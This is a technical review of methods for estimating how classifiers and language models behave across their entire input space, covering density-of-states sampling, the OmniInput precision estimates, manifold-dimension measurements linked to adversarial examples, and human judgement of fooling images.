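Whether such an image would turn up in practice depends on how inputs reach the model. Nguyen and colleagues worried that someone might show a security camera noise in place of a face, or hide a pattern in a web page to mislead an image search engine. The *SPOOK* images would be better suited to misleading a search engine, since an attacker with a copy of the model could make one in about 8.5 seconds on a single graphics processor. But the search engine would have to use exactly that model and leave the file unaltered. On other models the target ranked first in only 0.2% to 1.1% of cases, and even mild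 JPEG compression or a small crop made most of the images fail.

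## Estimates of model accuracy over the whole input space

To find out how common misread images are, researchers need the output distribution, which counts how many inputs in the input space receive each output value:

ρ(z) = the number of inputs x for which f(x) = z

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x. For a network that sorts images into 0s and 1s, the output is a single logit, negative for 0 and positive for 1. Logits can have any number of decimals, so researchers divide them into bins and count, for example, the images with logits between 4 and 5.

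These counts, together with the share of images in each bin that really show a 1, are enough to calculate precision and recall over every possible image. Liu and colleagues have tried to estimate the counts with a sampling method from physics and the shares with human annotators.

### Density of states

Physicists face a similar counting problem when they calculate a system's density of states, which is the number of arrangements of its parts that have a given energy. In *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, Liu and colleagues treat an image as an arrangement of pixels and the network's logit for it as the energy. In both cases a formula turns a long list of numbers into a single number, and the task is to count the lists that give each result, so the network doesn't need to have anything like physical energy.

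Ten coins are a simple example, with the number of heads as the energy. They have 1,024 arrangements, of which 252 have five heads and only one has ten. Tossing all ten coins repeatedly will give ten heads about once in 1,024 tries. With 784 coins, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, all heads would come up about once in 10^236 tries.

Because the counts are so large, physicists work with their natural logarithm, the entropy S = ln ρ. Five heads out of ten has an entropy of ln 252, or about 5.5, and ten heads has an entropy of 0. All 28-by-28 greyscale images together have an entropy of 784 × ln 256, or about 4,347.

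Random sampling fails for images because almost all possible images are static. Liu and colleagues studied a network whose logit for most static was about −55, while real digits had logits between −20 and 12. They estimated that images with logits around −20 are e^2000 times rarer than those around −55, so finding one by random sampling would take about 10^869 draws on average.

Starting from a real digit and changing one random pixel at a time helps only briefly. Suppose a picture of a 1 has 650 black background pixels. Each change hits the background 83% of the time, and a random new value is brighter than black in 255 cases out of 256. The picture soon turns into static. After that, a change to a given pixel has only a 1 in 256 chance of making it black again, so further changes practically never produce a digit again.

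### The gradient-based Wang-Landau sampler

The physicists Fugao Wang and David Landau described a way around this problem in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm*. A random walk visits all energies equally often if its probability of visiting each arrangement is inversely proportional to the number of arrangements with the same energy. These numbers are unknown at the start, so the algorithm starts by assuming they are all equal and corrects its estimates as it runs.

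Suppose each step of the walk turns over one of the ten coins at random. If all ten show heads, turning over any coin leaves nine heads. If nine show heads, only one of the ten coins can be turned over to give ten heads, so the walk would normally drift back towards five. Ten arrangements have nine heads and only one has ten, so the Wang-Landau rule accepts every step from nine to ten but only one in ten of the steps from ten to nine. The walk then moves in each direction between nine and ten heads equally often, and spends equal time at each.

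Liu and colleagues adapted the algorithm to neural networks by replacing the random changes with better-chosen ones. Their sampler works as follows:

1. **Start.** The sampler takes an image from the test set and sets up two tables with one entry per bin. Table S holds the running estimate of each bin's log-count, and table H holds the number of visits in the current round. Every entry starts at zero. Liu and colleagues used 400 bins, each one logit wide, from −300 to 100.
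2. **Propose a change.** From S, the sampler works out whether higher or lower logits have the smaller estimated counts. From the network's weights, it then calculates which pixel changes would move the logit in that direction, and picks one of them at random, with the more promising changes more likely. This technique, Gibbs-With-Gradients, tends to choose pixels along the edge of a pen stroke rather than in the empty background.
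3. **Accept or reject it.** The sampler accepts a change from image x to image x′ with this probability:

A = min(1, e^(S(x) − S(x′)) · q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x))

4. **Update the tables.** The sampler adds a fixed increment, ln f, to S for the bin of the current image, and adds 1 to H for the same bin. After a rejection, the current image is still the old one.
5. **Check for flatness.** If the most visited and least visited bins differ by less than the average number of visits, the round ends. The sampler then sets H back to zero, halves ln f, keeps S and starts another round.

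In the acceptance rule, S(x) is the estimated log-count of the bin containing x, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. If the current bin has S = 12 and the proposed one has S = 10, the first factor is e^2, which is above 1, so the sampler accepts the move unless the second factor is small. For the reverse move, the first factor is e^−2, or about 0.135. The second factor corrects for the guided choice of pixels. Without it, bins that are easy to reach by following the gradient would seem fuller than they are.

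The increments make the walk less and less likely to stay at logits it has already visited. Large increments in early rounds push the walk quickly across the range of logits, and smaller ones in later rounds refine the estimate. *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models* states that once the histogram of visits is flat, the accuracy of the log-counts is proportional to ln f.

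The flatness check is rather lenient. With an average of 1,000 visits per bin, a round could end with 600 visits in one bin and 1,500 in another. The check must also have excluded bins that the sampler never reached. If it had included them, the difference between the most and least visited bins would have equalled the highest count, which is never below the average, so the round could not have ended. The digit network's logits covered only about 73 of the 400 bins, and passing the check would not reveal whether the sampler had missed a range of logits.

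Halving ln f can also cause problems. In physics, the error of the Wang-Landau method can stop shrinking if this increment falls too fast, so the usual remedy is to reduce the increment in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states* describes one of many attempts to improve the method. Liu and colleagues combined two techniques that each have a proof of convergence, but did not prove that the combination converges.

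### What the sampler found for 0s and 1s

Liu and colleagues first checked the sampler on their toy set of 2^25 images, each 5 by 5 pixels. The network for this set classified 99.7% of test images correctly. After rescaling, the sampler's histogram almost exactly matched the one from counting every image.

This is good evidence that the method works on small problems, but the log-counts in the toy case can't exceed 25 × ln 2, or about 17. For full-sized digits they reach the thousands. An error too small to notice in the toy case could grow very large over that range.

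The toy network's logits had a single broad peak around −5, so it classified most images as 0s. The researchers had expected most logits to be near 0, where the network is undecided, with a small peak on either side for real 0s and 1s. The sampled images that the network classified as 1s had white pixels in the centre.

The network for full-sized digits was a small convolutional network with 97.8% accuracy on test images. Its output distribution peaked at the lowest logits, around −55, and fell steadily from there. At a logit of −55, the network gives the answer "1" a probability of about 1 in 10^24. It classified static as a 0 with more confidence than any real 0 in the test set. Liu and colleagues conjectured that this may be because static is closer to 0s than to 1s. The average pixel-by-pixel distance from static was 0.3121 to the 0s and 0.3236 to the 1s, a difference of less than 4%.

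The network is wrong with high confidence about nearly every possible image when it is used to choose between 0 and 1, but right about nearly all of them when it is used only to detect the digit 1.

A filter that rejected images with logits below about −20 would also remove most of this static. It would keep the test digits, which all had logits of about −20 or higher, and remove all but roughly one in 10^869 of the possible images. The usual rule of rejecting low-confidence answers would instead keep the static and reject the digits, because static gets the most confident answers. The logit filter would still let through about 10^1,019 images, almost all of them unrecognisable, but these would be a problem mainly if someone searched for them.

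The guided changes made sampling much faster. With random changes, the original Wang-Landau method took 60 million steps, or about ten days, to get from −55 to −53. The new sampler covered the range from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

For every five units of logit, Liu and colleagues then collected 200 images, each separated from the last by 50,000 pixel changes, or an average of 64 per pixel. They found no recognisable digit among the hundreds of images, even at logits typical of real digits. Images with higher logits more often had black backgrounds. They concluded that the network relies heavily on the background and doesn't really understand the shapes of digits, though they called for more rigorous experiments.

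The first part of this conclusion is plausible, but the samples don't establish the second. A sampler of this kind returns the most common images at a given logit. Suppose a network raises the logit both for the shape of a 1 and for certain textures on a black background. If far more images have the textures than the shape, the samples will show textures, even if the network recognises shapes well. The missing digits show that an image can get a high logit without a recognisable shape, but the network may still use shape when there is one.

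Some of the published counts are also impossible. Liu and colleagues report that images with a logit of 18 are e^5500 times rarer than those around −55. But the whole input space contains only e^4347 images, so a bin that much smaller than another would contain far less than one image. The sampler found images there, so the estimate is off by a factor of at least e^1153, or about 10^500. The counts came from the fifth round, when halving had shrunk the increment by a factor of at most 32. Liu and colleagues describe the result as rough. The steady fall in counts from negative to positive logits may well be right, but the bin sizes at the upper end, where the network answers "1", are unreliable.

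Liu and colleagues also tried ResNet-18, a deeper network that classified every test image correctly. Its logits on unrecognisable images went down to about −220, so it was even more confident than the small network. The sampler got stuck at a sharp drop in the counts around −33, and they had to run it separately between −30 and 20 to reach the logits of real digits. The sampler had not converged, and they drew no conclusions about this network's counts.

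### How OmniInput calculates precision and recall

*OmniInput* adds human judgement to the counts. It also uses a faster way of proposing changes, which alters many pixels at once. Annotators first look through the training data to learn what the model is supposed to recognise. Then they score sampled images from each bin between 0, for an image that is nothing like the target class, and 1, for a perfect match. The average score in a bin is r(z). If the model accepts every image with a logit of at least λ as a 1, its precision is

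precision(λ) = Σ r(z) · ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z)

with both sums running over the bins from λ upwards. The numerator estimates how many accepted images are real 1s, and the denominator is the number of accepted images. Recall has the same numerator:

recall(λ) = Σ r(z) · ρ(z) / N

The denominator of recall, N, is the number of 1s in the whole input space. N is unknown but the same for every model, so Liu and colleagues compare only the numerators, which they call unnormalised recall.

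For example, suppose a model's positive logits fall into three bins:

| Logit | Images in bin, ρ(z) | Average score, r(z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Above 10 | 1 | 1 |

The results depend on the threshold:

| Images accepted | Number accepted | Unnormalised recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit above 10 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Logit above 5 | 1,001 | 501 | 50.05% |
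| Logit above 0 | 1,001,001 | 501 | 0.05% |

The plain average of the three scores is 0.5, but precision at the lowest threshold is only 0.05%, because nearly all the accepted images are in the first bin. With real networks the counts differ by much larger factors, so precision almost equals the average score in whichever bin above the threshold has the most images.

Recall is more sensitive than precision to small errors in the scores. If the true average in the first bin were 0.001 instead of 0, the bin would contain 1,000 real 1s. Precision would rise from 0.05% to 0.15%, which would hardly affect a decision about whether to use the model. But unnormalised recall would triple, from 501 to 1,501, which could change the model's rank.

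In the first version of *OmniInput*, the small digit network with 97.87% test accuracy had a precision near zero. So did a larger network for CIFAR-10 photographs, which had 93.34% test accuracy, although the sampler's estimate of the counts for this larger network had not yet converged.

Rough counts are less of a problem for precision than for recall. If the bin with the most accepted inputs contains only noise, precision is near zero whether that bin is 10^100 or 10^600 times larger than the next. The finding of near-zero precision is therefore fairly secure, but it is little help to a buyer choosing between networks, because two networks may both have near-zero precision even if one accepts a trillion times as much noise as the other.

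### Annotators and an automatic substitute

In the first version, three annotators scored between 10 and 50 images per bin, and their scores sometimes differed. This hardly matters for static, which people can agree isn't a 1. They are more likely to disagree about images with a faint stroke in the noise, and those images determine where precision starts to rise.

In a small check of the later version for language models, two people scored how understandable the same sampled text was. Their average scores across six neighbouring bins ranged from 0.19 to 0.26. The spread between the two people was as small as 0.01 in some bins and as large as 0.05 in the lowest-scoring one. Because 0.05 is most of the 0.07 difference between the highest and lowest bins, another two people might rank the bins differently. Liu and colleagues also noticed that people disagreed more about some models' samples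 than about others', so a difference in score between two such models could partly reflect who did the scoring. They accept that the method needs care where people have very different views.

An automatic score would save labour and remove these disagreements. Liu and colleagues tried the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a common measure of the quality of generated images. It runs generated and real images through a network trained on photographs, then compares the average and spread of the network's internal features for the two sets. A low distance is supposed to mean the generated images resemble the real ones. But samples that looked like digits and meaningless samples had similar FID scores.

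The metamer experiments suggest one reason this could happen. They produced noise with nearly the same internal features as a photograph, so a score that depends on a network's features may not distinguish the two. This makes FID a poor replacement for annotators on images that people can't recognise.

### Rare images in a huge bin

If annotators find nothing recognisable in a sample, the true share of recognisable images may still be above zero. With n independent samples, the largest share that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

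1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit is 26% for 10 samples, about 6% for 50, and 1.5% for 200. These limits are enough to conclude that precision is low. The true shares are probably far smaller, but we can't tell from the samples how much smaller.

Even a tiny share of the images can be an astronomical number, which matters for recall. If each pixel in one clear handwritten 0 can take any of 17 neighbouring brightness values, there are 17^784, or about 10^965, variations of that image. They look slightly grainy, but the digit is still visible. By the sampler's estimate, the bin around a logit of −20 contains about 10^1,019 images. If all the variations were in that bin, they would make up one image in 10^54, and no sample that people could score would include one.

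Suppose a second network correctly places a million times as many recognisable 0s in a bin of the same size. The annotators would again see only noise and give an average score of 0, so the estimated recall would be zero for both networks despite this difference. The estimate is also far too low for the digits people write, since the small network got nearly 98% of those right on an ordinary test set.

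Solving this would require steering the sampler towards recognisable images, for example with a second model that generates plausible digits, rather than adding more annotation. Liu and colleagues object to evaluating one model with another because the second model has unknown biases, and *OmniInput* takes all its samples from the model under test. The objection is reasonable, but without a second model the recall estimate is based on samples that may never contain a correct example. A generator with known flaws would probably be more useful to people who need to know how many real digits a classifier misses.

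### From static to text

The aim of *OmniInput* changed as Liu and colleagues revised it. The 2023 abstract covers inputs that people can't recognise. The 2024 revision tests language models, and its abstract mentions neither such inputs nor safety.

The phrase "Internet scale" in its title refers to the number of inputs, and none of the test text comes from the internet. For GPT-2, the input space consists of strings of 25 or 100 tokens. Most of these strings are gibberish, just as most grids of pixels look like static.

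The output value is now the negative log-likelihood (NLL), averaged over a text's tokens, which is higher when the model assigns those tokens lower probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of 13.5%, the NLL would be 2, and at 1.8% it would be 4. People score whether the text is understandable, so the method now tests whether text with a high probability under the model also makes sense to people, rather than testing answers to a question.

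Liu and colleagues replaced the Wang-Landau sampler with two other techniques from physics, parallel tempering and histogram reweighting. Parallel tempering runs several copies of a random walk at once. Some explore widely, others stay close to high-scoring text, and the copies can swap places. These walks visit high-scoring text too often, but by a known factor, which histogram reweighting corrects for afterwards. For example, a walk might visit each input with probability proportional to e^g, where g is the input's score. If it visits a bin with g = 3 and a bin with g = 1 equally often, the second bin must contain e^2, or about 7.4, times as many inputs as the first.

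A test of the new procedure used a small model that generates strings of eight digits whose sum is divisible by 30. All 10^8 possible strings could be checked, and the estimated counts and scores were very close to the true ones. The test needed no annotator because arithmetic determines which strings are correct. However, about 3.8% of all strings meet the rule, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain around 38 correct ones. In the digit experiment, by contrast, nobody found a correct example among hundreds of samples. The test therefore supports the method's arithmetic but doesn't address correct inputs that are too rare to sample.

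In the language experiments, annotators scored only text within a chosen range of NLL:

| Models | Tokens | NLL range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 2.0 to 4.0 | High precision for both, neither clearly better |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 4.0 to 5.0 | Low precision for both, medium better |
| Llama 1 and Llama 2, 7 billion parameters each | 25 | 3.5 to 4.5 | Llama 1 better |

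Liu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's text is generally easy to understand at 25 tokens and hard to understand at 100. But the two experiments used different NLL ranges, and Liu and colleagues had already observed that GPT-2's short texts become hard to understand at an NLL above 5. Some of the difference may therefore come from the range rather than the length. Comparisons between models in the same row don't have this problem, though the result for the two Llama models applies only to the chosen range.

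The upper end of the NLL range strongly affects measured precision. A string of 25 tokens with an NLL of z per token has a probability of e^(−25z), and probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most e^(25z) strings can have that NLL. Raising z from 4 to 5 raises this limit by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion. If the actual counts grow anything like as fast, precision over the whole range depends almost entirely on the text near its upper end, so the choice of cut-off largely determines the score.

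The lower cut-off leaves out repetitive text, such as one sample that repeatedly listed grocery stores and restaurants. The model assigns such text a high probability, although people see little meaning in it. Of all its disagreements with people, the model is most confident in these, much like a classifier shown fooling images. Such strings are relatively rare, so including them would hardly change precision over the whole range but would lower the score at strict thresholds.

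The researchers also applied the method to DistilBERT, a small language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly classified 91% of ordinary test sentences. At a strongly positive logit of 7, the sampled texts were strings of unrelated words that included a few such as "dazzling", "vibrant" or "refreshing". Liu and colleagues concluded that the model relied mainly on positive keywords rather than grammar. As with the digits, the samples show that keywords are enough for a positive answer, but not that the model ignores grammar in a normal review.

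Reading the samples revealed problems that a precision score would not show. The small GPT-2 model kept producing email addresses before a particular greeting, and some of its samples listed companies with mismatched addresses. Liu and colleagues suggested that private data might have leaked in both cases. Finding such problems may be the method's most practical use for a developer, since it requires neither accurate counts nor a complete set of labels.

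### Comparing two models

To compare the recall of two models, researchers need counts on a common scale. The total number of inputs is known for images, but the number of strings in a range of NLL is not, and the sampler gives only relative counts. Liu and colleagues therefore use the inputs that fall in the range for both models. In their example, 500 inputs fall in the range for the first model and 200 for the second, and 100 of these are shared. About 10 of 50 samples from the first model will be in the shared set, so the first model's set must be about five times as large as the shared one. About 25 of 50 samples from the second model will be in it, so the second set is about twice as large. The resulting ratio of 5 to 2 matches the true ratio of 500 to 200. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations, by checking how many fish in a catch are already tagged.

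The estimate becomes unreliable if the models have little in common. If only one input in a million from the first model were in the shared set, 50 samples would almost certainly contain none, and the calculation would fail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the related difficulty that inputs typical of one model can be very rare among those of another.

Each model also supplies its own test inputs, which may seem unfair. Liu and colleagues reply with an example of two models picking fluent sentences from the same enormous collection. One returns only sentences that repeat words, and the other returns three fluent sentences and two with stray words. People can tell which model did better without testing both on the same sentences. This is a good defence of comparing precision, but comparing recall also requires knowing how many fluent sentences each model missed, which can't be determined from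 the sentences it returned.

*Model-diff* (2024) applies the same scoring to disagreements between two language models. It samples text typical of model A, measures how far model B's NLL differs from A's on each sample, and groups the samples by the size of this difference. Annotators again score samples from 0 to 1, and the method weights their average scores by the estimated counts. If precision and recall are both low for text that is likely under A but not under B, A has given a low NLL to a lot of bad text and B's higher NLL is correct. An evaluator can use this to decide which model to trust when they differ, without scoring everything on which they agree.

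The 2025 journal version of *OmniInput* includes images again. According to its abstract, Liu and colleagues evaluate several versions of GPT-2, the open language model OLMo, DistilBERT and computer vision models. Their stated aim is to find weaknesses that fixed test sets miss, with only a modest amount of annotation. This is easier to defend than the original aim, because a few unexpected samples can reveal a weakness even if nobody knows how many more there are.

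## Measurements of the set of images a model assigns to a class

Sampling shows what kinds of images a model accepts, but gives unreliable counts of them. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues instead measured how many dimensions the set of accepted images has. They concluded that the images a standard network confidently labels "cat" spread through almost the whole input space, and that this is why a tiny change to a photograph of a dog can make the network label it "cat". If they are right, confident answers to static and errors on recognisable photographs have the same cause, which would be a strong reason to include unrecognisable images in safety evaluations.

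### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it assigns to c with more than 90% confidence:

PM(c) = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here x is an image whose pixel values are between 0 and 1, and p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c. The name is loose, since such a set need not be a smooth surface.

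Nobody can list every image a model assigns to a class, so the researchers collected up to a million examples. Each example started as random static, which a program adjusted by gradient ascent until the model's confidence in the class passed 90%. After each step, the program reset pixel values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Some earlier searches for fooling images also used gradient ascent.

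### Two measures of dimension

The participation ratio counts the directions in which a set of images varies substantially. A computer finds the direction in which the images vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variances along these directions are λ_1, λ_2 and so on up to λ_D, where D is the number of values in an image, and the participation ratio is

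d = (λ_1 + … + λ_D)² / (λ_1² + … + λ_D²)

Three directions are enough to show how it works:

| Variances | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 144/48 = 3 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 144/72 = 2 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 144/102 = 1.4 |

Directions with little variance add little to the result. Changing the second row to 6, 6 and 0.1 raises the result only from 2 to 2.03, although the images now vary in three directions.

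*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other measure, which uses only the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In a space with many dimensions, volume grows so fast with radius that the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. In d dimensions, half of the images have a ratio of second to first distance above 2^(1/d). This is 1.41 for 2 dimensions, 1.035 for 20 and 1.0014 for 500, so d can be estimated from the ratios. For high dimensions, an accurate estimate would require an impossibly large sample, and Salvatore and colleagues treat their results for networks as lower bounds.

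### Standard networks, CLIP and robust networks

The table gives participation ratios for natural photographs of a class and for the images that networks assign to it.

| Network | Values per image | Natural photographs | Network's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
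| CLIP | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

The nearest-neighbour measure gave a dimension of about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, at least 500 for the standard network and about 150 for the most robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They infer that networks confidently classify as cats exponentially many images that people would not.

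For CLIP, the set contained every image with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". The set for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the sets for real captions, and all the samples looked like noise. Ordinary photographs reach only about 0.3 with simple captions (white noise reaches 0.25), so the set for "bedroom" leaves out ordinary photographs of bedrooms. The experiment shows that someone can tune noise to match almost any text far better than a photograph does. It shows less about which images CLIP would mistake for bedrooms in normal use, when the model picks the most similar caption from a list.

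Judging by eye, Salvatore and colleagues found some recognisable samples from the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these included horses, dogs and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses at ratios of about 300. At 43% robust accuracy, the ratios were still between 1,397 and 3,016, and every sample looked like noise. They also found that the main directions of variation in the robust networks' sets matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance, so a set can lose most of its dimensions without coming to resemble photographs in other ways.

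### The link to adversarial perturbations

The proposed explanation is geometric. A set with more dimensions runs through more of the input space, so any given image, including a photograph of a dog, is closer to it. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions and a randomly placed centre:

expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

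The distance is measured from a random image to the ellipsoid, and R is the root mean square (a kind of average) of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10 images have a squared distance of about 3,072/6, or 512. If the ellipsoid is long enough to reach the random image along its own d directions, only the other D − d directions contribute to the distance. The second term adds the shortfall if the ellipsoid is too short.

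With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 510 for 10 dimensions, 262 for 1,500 and 50 for the full 3,072. (The formula alone gives 11 for 3,072 dimensions, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so ignores the effect of the short radii.) Size matters as much as dimension. A ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions is at a squared distance of 468, nearly as far away as a single random point.

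Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and the program had to change static more to reach those sets. The squared distance from static to the set ranged from almost zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. When the program started from photographs of other things, the distances to the "truck" set were slightly shorter than those from static but closely tracked them. This is the most direct evidence that the two problems are connected, since the networks that classify static as a "truck" after a small change also do so with photographs.

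The distances match attack results better for standard networks than for robust ones. An attack within the usual limit of 8 steps per value can cover a squared distance of only about 3. Standard networks have confident sets within that range, but the ellipsoid at a distance of 50 would be out of reach. The network with 71% robust accuracy still gets 29% of test photographs wrong under attack, although the confident sets of the most robust networks are hundreds of units away on average. An attack only has to make a wrong class rank first, not reach 90% confidence, and photographs near a boundary between classes are easier to attack than average ones.

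### What people would accept as a cat

The comparison with people relies on natural photographs, but people also recognise a cat in a slightly noisy picture. If each of a photograph's 3,072 values can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, the photograph has about 17^3,072 versions, or 10^3,780. These versions vary in every available direction, so the set of images that people would call a cat also has, strictly speaking, all 3,072 dimensions.

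Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio. Independent noise adds the same amount to every variance. If the noise is a tenth as strong as the natural variation between photographs, the ratio rises from 10 to 10.2, and if it is equally strong, to about 40. Surrounding a cat with strong noise has a much larger effect. Suppose someone pastes each 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 cat into the middle of a 224-pixel square of newly generated static. People who recognise the original photographs should still recognise the cats. If the values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, the participation ratio is about 33,000, compared with 20 for natural photographs of the same size.

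Even faint noise can affect the nearest-neighbour measure if the sample is dense enough. Facco and colleagues tested the measure on a flat plane of 50,000 points with slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct answer, 2. In larger samples, neighbours were so close together that noise dominated the distances between them, and the estimate rose. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) also found that this method greatly overestimates the dimension of noisy data. CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 photographs per class, and these differ by much more than faint noise. But if the sample contained a thousand noisy copies of each photograph, an image's nearest neighbours would nearly always be copies of the same photograph, and the measure would mostly reflect the noise.

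Even for plain photographs, published participation ratios for a CIFAR-10 class disagree, with one figure of 10 and another of about 260. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) gives the higher figure, but also reports that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. If so, the ratio can't exceed 98/0.9², or 121, so the lower figure is more plausible.

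The claim that networks accept exponentially many more images than people do may still be true. If a network confidently labelled one in a billion images of random static as a cat, its set of cat images would contain about 10^7,389 images. The slightly noisy versions of all the CIFAR-10 cats number only about 10^3,784. Testers can measure the share of random static that a network assigns to a class by running the network on samples of it, without estimating any dimensions, but only for classes the network assigns fairly often.

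### The effect of starting from static

In a standard network, the program hardly has to change the static before it reaches 90% confidence. The finished samples are therefore almost the same images as the static it started with, and they inherit its dimension. The participation ratio of pure static is 3,072 in theory, but a finite sample gives a slightly lower figure, a bias that Chun and colleagues analyse in detail. For N images of static, the expected result is roughly

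3,072 / (1 + 3,072/N)

A million small images of static give 3,063, and the same calculation for static in ImageNet's format gives about 130,800. Salvatore and colleagues' results for standard networks, about 3,060 and over 130,000, are thus practically what they would have got by measuring static without a network. The nearest-neighbour measure has a similar problem. By a rough calculation, a million small images of static would score a little over 400, close to the 412 and 420 that CLIP's sets for "cat" and "truck" scored in that format.

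The experiment still made the important finding that almost every image of static is very close to one the network confidently classifies as a cat. The evidence for this is the short distance. The high dimension largely follows from that distance and the choice of starting images, so the correlation between distance and dimension is partly built into the method. A short search preserves the variety of the static, while a long search that turns every image into something like a horse removes much of it. Starting from plain squares of a single colour, which vary in only three dimensions, would probably give a far lower participation ratio for the same standard network.

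Feather and colleagues also started from noise. They found that changing the optimisation procedure altered how their metamers looked, but people still failed to recognise them. This suggests that the unrecognisable results don't depend on one search procedure, although it doesn't validate the dimension estimates.

Fort and colleagues' 2022 paper, which shares two authors with the 2026 one, gives better evidence that these sets have many dimensions. They started from a photograph of another class and allowed changes only within a random flat slice through the input space. They then increased the number of dimensions in the slice until the search usually found an image with 50% confidence in the target class. In three-dimensional space, two flat objects usually meet only if their dimensions add up to at least three, so a line usually meets a plane but misses another line. By the same reasoning,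 if slices with s dimensions are just enough to hit a set, the set has about 3,072 − s dimensions. In a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set for every class had more than 3,000 dimensions. The kind of starting image did not affect the result.

### Closeness without volume

Salvatore and colleagues write that a set with 3,060 dimensions fills nearly all of image space. This can't be literally true of every class, because a network can't be more than 90% confident in each of two classes for the same image. On average, each class's set can fill at most a tenth of the space when there are ten classes, and at most a thousandth for ImageNet's thousand classes.

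A set of images can be tiny and still be close to almost every image. Static images have average values near the midpoint of 127.5, and only about one in two million at CIFAR-10 size averages above 134. But raising every value by 8, where the scale allows it, brings more than four-fifths of them above 134. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the general principle that, in a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can be close to many points. An evaluator who estimates the share of static that a network misclassifies may therefore get a very low figure even if an attacker can slightly change nearly any image into one that the network misclassifies.

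Earlier researchers used this kind of geometry to argue that adversarial examples might be unavoidable. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proved a bound for a simple artificial dataset that relates a classifier's error rate to the average distance to its nearest error. But such results depend on how the images are distributed. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), theory alone can't settle whether adversarial examples are unavoidable if the images of a class are concentrated in small regions, and checking the stricter conditions that would guarantee robustness is generally intractable for real photographs. An advantage of Salvatore and colleagues' approach is that it concerns a property of the network, which training can change, rather than the fixed number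 of pixels.

### Correlation and cause

Comparing the 18 networks doesn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness. Adversarial training could produce both, because it pushes the other classes' sets away from photographs and perhaps from static too. If it does push them away from static, the program has to change the static more, and the measured dimension falls.

The fixed 90% threshold may also exaggerate the correlation. Robust networks typically have only 60% to 70% confidence in CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks, so their sets leave out many of these photographs. Halving all of a network's logits would shrink its set without changing its answers or its robust accuracy. With two classes, for example, one logit would have to exceed the other by 4.4 on the original scale to reach 90% confidence, instead of 2.2. A fairer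 comparison would give each network its own threshold, such as its median confidence on real photographs. The sampling also differed between networks, because some of the more robust ones needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks learn faint patterns that help to predict the class but that people can't interpret. Salvatore and colleagues object that this wouldn't explain why the whole set of images assigned to a class has fewer dimensions in robust networks, but it might. If a faint pattern is enough for a network to answer "cat", adding it to almost any static would make it do so confidently, while a network trained to ignore such patterns would require larger changes. The set's high dimension would then be a result of relying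 on faint patterns, not the cause of the errors.

Fort and colleagues found the opposite correlation in their 2022 experiments. Networks that were more robust to random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption had higher-dimensional sets. Larger training sets also raised the dimension, while training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. Averaging several networks improved performance but lowered the dimension. These results are compatible with the later ones, because they concern a different measure and mostly random damage rather than deliberate attacks. But they mean that a developer can't treat low dimension as a general sign of a reliable network.

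A direct test would shrink the sets without adversarial training on photographs, then attack the photographs. It could start with the networks that Hein and colleagues trained to have low confidence on and around noise. If those networks resisted attacks on photographs much better than ordinary ones, that would greatly strengthen the case that the two problems share a cause. If they didn't, developers could fix a network's answers to noise and leave its errors on photographs unchanged.

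## Experiments on whether people can judge these images

The researchers who produced fooling images mostly judged by eye that nobody could recognise them. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested this judgement on several thousand people, usually by showing them an image with a list of possible labels. The two best-known studies reached opposite conclusions, partly because they scored the answers differently and offered different labels.

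### Guessing what the machine said

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants about a machine that identifies what a picture shows but sometimes gives surprising answers. They then showed participants images that had caused such answers and asked them to guess the machine's answer. Each experiment had a new group of about 200 people, except the last, which had 400.

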